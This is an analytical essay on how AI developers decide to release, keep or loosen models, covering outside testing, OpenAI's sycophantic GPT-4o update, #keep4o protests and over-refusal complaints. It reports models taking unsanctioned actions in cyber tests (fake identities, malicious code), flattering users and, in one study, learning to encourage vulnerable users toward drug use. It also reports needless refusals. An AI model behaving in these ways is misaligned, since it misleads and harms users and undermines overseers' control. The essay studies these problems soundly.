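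Anthropic paused in response to the speed of development in general, whereas OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came after testers found faults in a finished model. Anthropic hadn't trained the next Claude model yet, so customers who wanted it had no test results to dispute.

### Can developers assess their own models?

One reason to distrust these assessments is that companies earn money from releasing the models they assess. A developer chooses many of the tests, judges the safeguards, and decides how much risk is acceptable. It can also loosen its own rules. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities.

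A developer may even profit from caution, because a warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its pause, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that had raised $81 billion. The rise doesn't reveal why Anthropic paused, and investors may have thought that a careful company was a better investment. But it does show that a pause doesn't necessarily hurt a company financially, so the decision alone can't prove that Anthropic put safety before profit. However, Axios cited a report that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, which suggests that they didn't all regard his warnings as good marketing.

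Outside testing is the usual answer to this problem, and it has found behavior that should worry the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no sales to lose by publishing bad results, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

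A tester from a separate organisation can still depend on the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. Testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but developers worry that deeper access could expose their secrets. Few organisations have the expertise and computing power to do the work. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish critical findings.

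Amodei wants to make outside testing compulsory. Ortutay reported that he called for testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. This would address some of the problems of selection and access, and go further than OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outsiders. However, Barez warned that companies could still capture such a system for their own benefit.

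Better testers would do less to reduce the uncertainty. They could establish whether Heron can break into a hospital network and how often its safeguards fail, but they would know much less about how many criminals will try, which hospitals will have repaired their systems, or whether the attackers could have used another company's model. Two independent teams could agree on every test result, yet one could estimate the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 1,000. In the Heron example, they would then give the developer opposite advice.

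## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and approval as a reason to release

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the personality of a model that was then widely used in ChatGPT and has since been retired. OpenAI released the update largely because people in a trial liked it. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people too much. User approval had influenced both the training of the new version and the decision to launch it.

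### From thumbs-up to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the fullest account of the update. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, staff test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. Training combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

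The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

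OpenAI called this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A system message gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message.

The new model did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

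Before each launch, OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call.

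The New York Times published a less flattering account in November 2025. The article, carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, a much more specific warning than the one OpenAI described. The two accounts differ on what the testers said, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test.

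OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model's responses validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system message that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

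So user feedback also helped to expose the fault, though OpenAI doesn't say how much it contributed compared with the staff's own observations. Someone who complains about a chatbot's personality after using it for a weekend is making a different judgement from someone who gives a thumbs-up to a single kind answer.

### Two separate errors

OpenAI trained the model to win users' approval, and it also treated their approval as evidence that the model was safe to release. These were separate mistakes. Even if OpenAI had left the ratings out of training, a badly written system message might still have made the model sycophantic, and users in the A/B test might still have preferred it. OpenAI might have found the problem before launch if it had also tested for sycophancy, even with the ratings in training.

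Willison, in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That criticism is a little harsh if OpenAI's account is right, because a feeling that something is slightly off is hard to act on, and a company that cancelled every update that bothered a tester might release very few. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Georgetown Law cites the missing test as a sign that the company released the update prematurely.

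### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

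OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy and using the scores in training. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to look for sycophancy as well as to learn what people liked. It later added tests for emotional reliance on the model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. These are all OpenAI's own measurements, and the system card's section on sycophancy doesn't give a score that would stop a launch.

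The best evidence that behaviour can now block a release is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of deception, which was on the 2025 list. But OpenAI had found high levels of deception in that model. It isn't clear that the company would now hold back a popular model with good test results because its testers felt uneasy, which was the choice it faced in April 2025.

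There is less evidence that OpenAI introduced the alpha phase. The GPT-5 card mentions A/B tests for sycophancy but no opt-in trial. The release process that OpenAI described in November 2026 includes small user trials and limited previews, which could serve the same purpose. User preference has also remained part of training. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each message, partly on which responses people preferred and partly on measured correctness. This doesn't break a promise, since OpenAI never said it would stop learning from feedback.

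### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

OpenAI would have learned about the flattery from the A/B test if people disliked it. The best-known experiments on how people respond to flattery from AI are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

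The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, mostly on seven-point scales, how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or make amends, how good the answers were, and whether they would use the model again.

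| Live-chat result | Sycophantic model compared with critical model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more. The effects on judgement were larger in the experiments with imagined disputes, where people's belief that they were right rose by 62 and 43 percent. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

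These results don't quite prove that people prefer flattery to honesty. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". An honest adviser would often say something in between. The researchers also didn't know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. The live experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and the researchers warn that the findings may not apply outside American culture.

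Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included the missing middle option by having 500 people talk briefly to a neutral chatbot as well as a sycophantic and a challenging one, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected if style made no difference. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

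Extra flattery may not win much extra approval, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails. The version instructed to put accuracy first was 82 percent accurate when a simulated user pushed back, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated two deliberately sycophantic versions, the more extreme of which was only 9 percent accurate under pressure, no higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference. The ordinary model was also already fairly sycophantic, so the results suggest that users mark a model down for disagreeing more than they mark it up for additional praise.

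Findings also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker pattern in three large collections of human choices. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28 percent of the time and less agreeable 20 percent of the time. In Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared answers, the figures were 16 and 14 percent.

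The effect in Arena was larger than the average. When users there made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap between the two percentages grew to 23 points. In Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative, so those annotators leaned towards the less agreeable answer. An A/B test inside a chatbot is probably more like Arena, because in both, ordinary users are reacting to their own conversations.

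### What happens when developers train on user feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when people would respond to its chatbot with a heart emoji, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Meta then trained versions of a Llama model to earn hearts, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

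A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent, which is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. On the company's internal measure, helpfulness fell by 4 percent with the small weight and 16 percent with the larger one, and safety scores also fell. The model's replies became more cheerful, and with the larger weight they sometimes included repeated goodbyes, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Han and colleagues also noticed that the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals.

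They nevertheless suggest using the predicted rate of hearts to help decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions, the prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts. They add that it should be used with separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because by itself it mainly measures a positive tone. OpenAI had other checks in April 2025 too, but none of its launch tests covered sycophancy, the fault that users' approval was hiding.

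More worryingly, a model may learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change.

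The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote hints about gullibility into their descriptions, so a model might find vulnerable people harder to identify in real use. But the experiment shows how an average can hide the problem. Suppose 80 percent of users approve of a model. If approval rises from 80 to 95 percent among the vulnerable 2 percent and stays the same for everyone else, a product team would see overall approval improve slightly, to 80.3 percent.

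### Where the argument from approval fails

The argument for releasing a model because users like it needs several premises:

1. People in the trial liked the new version.
2. They resembled the people who would use it after release.
3. If the new version were harming its users, they would like it less.
4. It would not seriously harm anyone else.
5. Therefore, the new version is safe to release.

OpenAI had good evidence that people in the trial liked the update, and it has not suggested that they were unusual. The premise that failed was that harmed users would like the model less. Flattery can please people and harm them at the same time. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people became less willing to repair a relationship but rated the model higher. The assumption about other people is also doubtful, because those affected by a user's behaviour, such as a friend who never gets an apology,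 don't take part in the A/B test.

A good A/B result is decent evidence that an update hasn't introduced faults that people notice, such as broken code or needless refusals.

A good A/B test result can be evidence that an update is sycophantic. Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidate updates make a model noticeably more sycophantic, and that these win 70 percent of their A/B tests while the others win 50 percent. There will be 14 sycophantic winners and 40 others, so the chance that an update is sycophantic rises from 20 percent before the test to 26 percent after a win. These figures are invented, but the chance will rise whenever sycophancy makes an update more likely to win.

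### Could better feedback repair it?

One reply is that OpenAI asked its users too early. Someone who acts on bad advice may think less of it a month later, so a developer could collect ratings after the consequences appear. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction is consistent with this approach.

There is some evidence that the idea works. *RLHS* (2025) describes a training method in which evaluators see a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. If Heron told someone to stop taking a medicine, the evaluator would read what happened to that person next. *RLHS* reports that, in three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way helped users more than models trained on immediate ratings, while satisfaction stayed high. But a simulation can only correct for consequences it predicts, and the method may struggle where cause and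 effect are complicated.

Collecting real delayed ratings is harder. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a system called BITE that asks people to judge an answer both immediately and later, and connects their conversations to what they did afterwards. This requires personal data that many users may not want to share, and user control over that data is one of BITE's design goals.

Waiting doesn't help if the developer then measures the wrong thing. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks. Participants consistently rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, those who had used the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Participants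 rated each conversation just after it ended, so the study doesn't test whether they would have later changed their minds about the advice, but it suggests that three weeks of ordinary ratings would not have exposed the problem.

Retention has the same weakness. At Meta, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. If the New York Times account is right, HH was also the version people came back to most. A developer that used return visits to measure long-term satisfaction would have had another reason to release HH.

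Even if a developer asked users about outcomes at the right time, it would miss some harm. A person who never apologised to a friend because a chatbot took their side may still believe, a month later, that the chatbot was right. To find such cases, a developer has to test for sycophancy directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or ask someone other than the user.

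## User backlash as a reason to keep a model or loosen its safeguards

After the April 2025 rollback, an earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model that August, brought it back within days because users protested, and removed it again in February 2026 despite more protests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also relaxed some safeguards that had frustrated their users.

People who protest against a change may be saying that they want the old model, that it is good for them, or that the company owes it to them. They know best what they want, but they can be wrong about what is good for them. What the company owes them depends on what it sold and promised, whether or not the model is good for them. For example, a subscriber could love GPT-4o, grow lonelier from using it, and still deserve fair warning before OpenAI withdrew it.

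### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a way of working, and others missed a personality they had grown fond of. One post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. On Sunday, Sam Altman said the model would return, and he later said that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

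Only paying users got GPT-4o back. Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Selecting GPT-4o also didn't guarantee an answer from it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September that the system could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whatever model the user had selected.

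On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. This feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. After those improvements, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

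Users circulated petitions, and a week before the retirement a podcast host told Altman during a live recording that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. OpenAI retired the model on schedule, though Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks). OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists the retirement of GPT-5.1 on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to that model had to move again within a month.

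OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and Wu quotes a member of its technical staff who publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". But OpenAI's January announcement gave low use and better replacements, not safety, as the reasons for retiring GPT-4o. The company had brought the model back because enough people wanted it and removed it when it judged that too few still did, so the retirement is a poor example of a company overruling its users for their own good.

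OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but other software could still use it through OpenAI's API, the interface for outside developers, and some users started building their own replacements that way. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists one exception, chatgpt-4o-latest, the version meant to match the one in ChatGPT, which left the API on 17 February. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

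In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was continuing eight months after the model was withdrawn. According to the article, one supporter had asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as an archive, so that people could run it themselves and OpenAI wouldn't have to keep serving it.

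### How many people still chose it?

The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because most ChatGPT users couldn't. Free users had no access, and according to OpenAI's help page, workplace accounts showed older models in the menu only if legacy access was switched on. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT (an invented share), 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users. The figure also covers a single day, so it leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week but not on that day.

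OpenAI didn't publish how many people used GPT-4o. The press figure of 800,000 is 0.1 percent of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, but the 0.1 percent is a daily share. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied the same share to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. OpenAI could have given a much clearer picture by publishing the share of paying users who had chosen GPT-4o at least once in the previous month.

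### What the protesters said

The campaign's supporters gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI first removed and restored GPT-4o. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6 percent that did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

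Lai also examined why private disappointment turned into demands for rights. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 percent) also used the language of rights, choice or consent, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Language about grief and friendship did not increase in the same way. Lai suggests that people reacted against having the change imposed on them. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and complaining of being forced is already close to talking about rights, so the link may partly reflect how people phrase complaints.

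Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count under two reasons. The last column below loosely groups Wu's categories by the kind of claim they support.

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason | Kind of claim |
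|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity | 37% | It is good for me |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% | I want it |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | You owe it to me |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | I want it |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% | It is good for society |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | It is good for me |

Users made a specific demand in about 27,600 posts. The most common, in 46 percent of these posts, was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, which a company could do without keeping the model. Users asked for continued access in 42 percent. In a fifth, they opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including safety measures and the switching of sensitive conversations to another model. Only 1 percent of the posts included a demand for compensation or another specific remedy.

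These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons only on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement between five AI models and one person, and hasn't yet checked the coding of demands. Neither sample can be assumed to represent GPT-4o's users in general, because people chose whether to post. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each.

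### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that the newer models had less empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side, which had ten messages in each script. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. Three of them matter most here:

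| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding harmful advice. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding harmful advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

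Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in the balance between caution and engagement for a loss of empathy. Their explanation is that GPT-4o was more erratic and people remembered its best moments.

 o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, though, and nobody campaigned to save it. The researchers reply that far fewer people chatted with o4-mini, which may be true but is hard to test.

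The comparison also may not involve the models users had in mind. Paying users who lost GPT-4o in February moved to GPT-5.2, not GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman write that OpenAI was ending API access to GPT-4o that month, but OpenAI said there were no API changes at the time, and the researchers used the API to reach GPT-4o. The version that ended in February was chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI never released a permanent copy of that later version, according to Wu, and the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. Keeman and Keeman list their model only as GPT-4o, so they may have tested an older version than the one people were mourning.

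The scoring is another weakness, because the AI judge is a product of the first author's company and the researchers had no human ratings to check it against. A judge that rewards replies for acknowledging feelings might also miss humour or a familiar voice. The study is decent evidence that newer models can respond with empathy, but it doesn't show that users imagined the difference. Its results on crises matter more for users' welfare, because a person in distress may not notice that a warm reply has missed the danger.

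### Complaints about refusals

The other common kind of backlash is about over-refusal. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users reported a surge in blocked harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. A developer can check whether the blocked requests were dangerous, so such complaints can be right about the safeguard even when they come from a small, annoyed minority.

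In March 2026, OpenAI made one of the clearest changes in response to user complaints. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users had found the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, too cautious or "preachy", and it sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot. The old model begins with a long explanation of why it can't help anyone hit a real target, while the new one asks about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and starts on the physics.

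OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives safety results for both models. On a test built from difficult real conversations, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 7.4 to 13.4 percent for sexual content and from 7.7 to 10.5 percent for self-harm. The new model did better on some other measures, including non-violent crime and emotional reliance. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

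OpenAI doesn't say that reducing refusals caused the lower scores, and the new model differed in other ways. The test also used deliberately hard cases, so the model would fail much less often in ordinary conversations. Still, OpenAI released a model that users were likely to find less irritating, knowing that it had scored worse on two kinds of sensitive content.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a much broader safeguard, which blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. An automated classifier detected biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

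In August 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related requests sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could help with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, but it still could not help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

A developer can reduce mistaken blocks in two ways. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above 30. Raising the limit to 50 would let through more harmless requests, but also any dangerous ones that score between 30 and 50. Retraining the classifier to give harmless requests lower scores can let them through without also letting through more dangerous ones. Anthropic seems to have done some of both. It says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones and also allowed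 more of the "very likely benign" requests it had once blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but it doesn't publish how many the classifier misses.

Anthropic had expected the mistaken blocks before any user complained, so complaints probably influenced this change less than they influenced GPT-5.3 Instant. Complaints more clearly affected another Fable 5 safeguard, which restricted the model's use in developing frontier AI. After a backlash, the company decided to make this safeguard visible to users. Users were owed that openness, and Anthropic could provide it without removing the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that mistaken blocks might increase as the company refined its classifiers.

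### The case for heeding a backlash

Adults normally decide for themselves which habits and relationships are worth having, even when other people disapprove. OpenAI gives a similar principle, "treating adults like adults", as a basis for its plans for ChatGPT. This argument for deferring to users is strongest when the risk falls mainly on the person who chooses it. Someone who knows that GPT-4o flatters them and still wants it has a better claim than someone who wants a model without safeguards against hacking, because those safeguards protect other people.

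Removing a model can also cause users real losses. One creative professional in Lai's sample called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot might help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that some users could grieve for it as they would for a friend. Even if GPT-4o was bad for some of these people, removing it suddenly could have hurt them too.

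Wu points out that users also know what a change does to a particular task, while companies know only how a model performs in general. A new model can be better on average and still ruin a method that someone spent a year refining.

None of this obliges a company to run a model forever, but it is a good reason to give proper notice before retiring it. Platformer suggested at least several months, unless the model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave developers three months' warning that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, but it gave ChatGPT users, some of whom may have needed the time more, only 15 days' warning about GPT-4o.

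### The case against

Users' attachment to a model may itself be a symptom of harm. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that GPT-4o catered so well to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. If so, users would fight hardest to keep the models that harmed them most by making them dependent, and a company that gave in to the loudest protests would tend to keep its most harmful models.

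Some evidence supports this worry. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot but ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives. But people also protest when they lose something good for them, such as a therapist or a local library, so a protest alone can't show whether the attachment was healthy. Treating it as proof of harm would also be unfair to users, since nothing they said in the model's defence could count in its favour. In Wu's study, users objected to this kind of dismissal, including being called addicted or delusional, in about 13 percent of the posts with demands.

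The small size of the protest is another reason for caution. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample were about one for every 110,000 users. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to start a hashtag, and people who didn't notice that GPT-4o had failed to detect a crisis would not have posted about it.

The small number of complaints is a good reason to doubt that most users wanted GPT-4o back. But it does not justify ignoring a broken promise or a dangerous fault, because a company owes each customer what it promised them, and one reliable report may be enough to establish a fault.

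Developers hear complaints about refusals from the people a safeguard blocks, but not from the people it protects. A developer also can't decide alone to relax some safeguards, such as the filters that Anthropic added to Fable 5 at government request.

### Telling a safety-relevant complaint from a preference

A developer could sort complaints by asking whether the behaviour would still need investigating if the user had been delighted by it. If so, the complaint may be relevant to safety; otherwise, it is probably a preference. The complaints below are invented.

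| Complaint | If the user had been delighted | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The new model is cold" | No problem would remain | Offer a choice of tone |
| "It told me to double my medicine" | The advice would still be dangerous | Reproduce the fault and fix it |
| "It won't explain my blood test" | The filter would still have made a mistake | Retrain the filter and check what it now lets through |
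| "It won't help with my virology research" | The filter would still have worked as intended | Consider access for verified researchers |
| "You removed my model overnight" | Other customers would still have had no warning | Give notice next time |

The virology complaint is about the burden that a working safeguard puts on users, so the developer has to weigh that burden against the danger. Verified access can reduce the burden for some people. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several Claude models, but it has not yet made Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

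The test helps less with a message such as "I can't cope since you took GPT-4o away." The developer should take this distress seriously, whatever the writer thought of the model. But the distress could mean that GPT-4o was supporting the person, that it had made them dependent, or both. Temporary access and help finding other support might be sensible in any of these cases. To decide whether to keep the model available to everyone, the developer would need evidence about how the model's other users were doing.

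Classifying a complaint doesn't establish that it is true, and dislike of a model's tone is still only a preference even if a thousand people share it. When a complaint reveals an overcautious safeguard, the developer should, before testing a looser version, decide how much extra risk it would accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant before release and published the lower scores, but the system card doesn't include a threshold below which the scores would have stopped the launch.

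## User reports as evidence of harm

"It told me to double my medicine" is a harm report even if the user checked with a pharmacist first and came to no harm, because the fault she describes could injure someone else. A quality complaint is only that an answer was worse than the user wanted. Bystanders can also report harm, so this evidence can come from people who never rate or vote on a model.

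Reports of harm are hard to separate from ordinary complaints in practice. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' written comments on software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. They set aside 77 of 467 comments as unrelated to safety, such as requests for new features. The other 390 still ranged from wrong doses to untidy layout. A misspelt word may be a nuisance in one note and name the wrong drug in another, so somebody has to read each comment to judge whether it describes a risk to patients.

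### From support ticket to fix

Suppose a user of the invented model Heron sends a support ticket about the doubled medicine. Staff following the incident procedure in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would first decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A ticket goes through the same process as an alert from automated monitoring.

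A response team then investigates the root cause, the number of people affected and the damage, and contains the problem if needed. For Heron, the team might search for similar conversations and try to reproduce the answer. It could then add a warning to the model's standing instructions, send questions about medicines to another model, or restore the previous version. A lasting fix, such as retraining, comes later, and the company may also hold a retrospective. The company separately checks whether the law requires it to tell the authorities.

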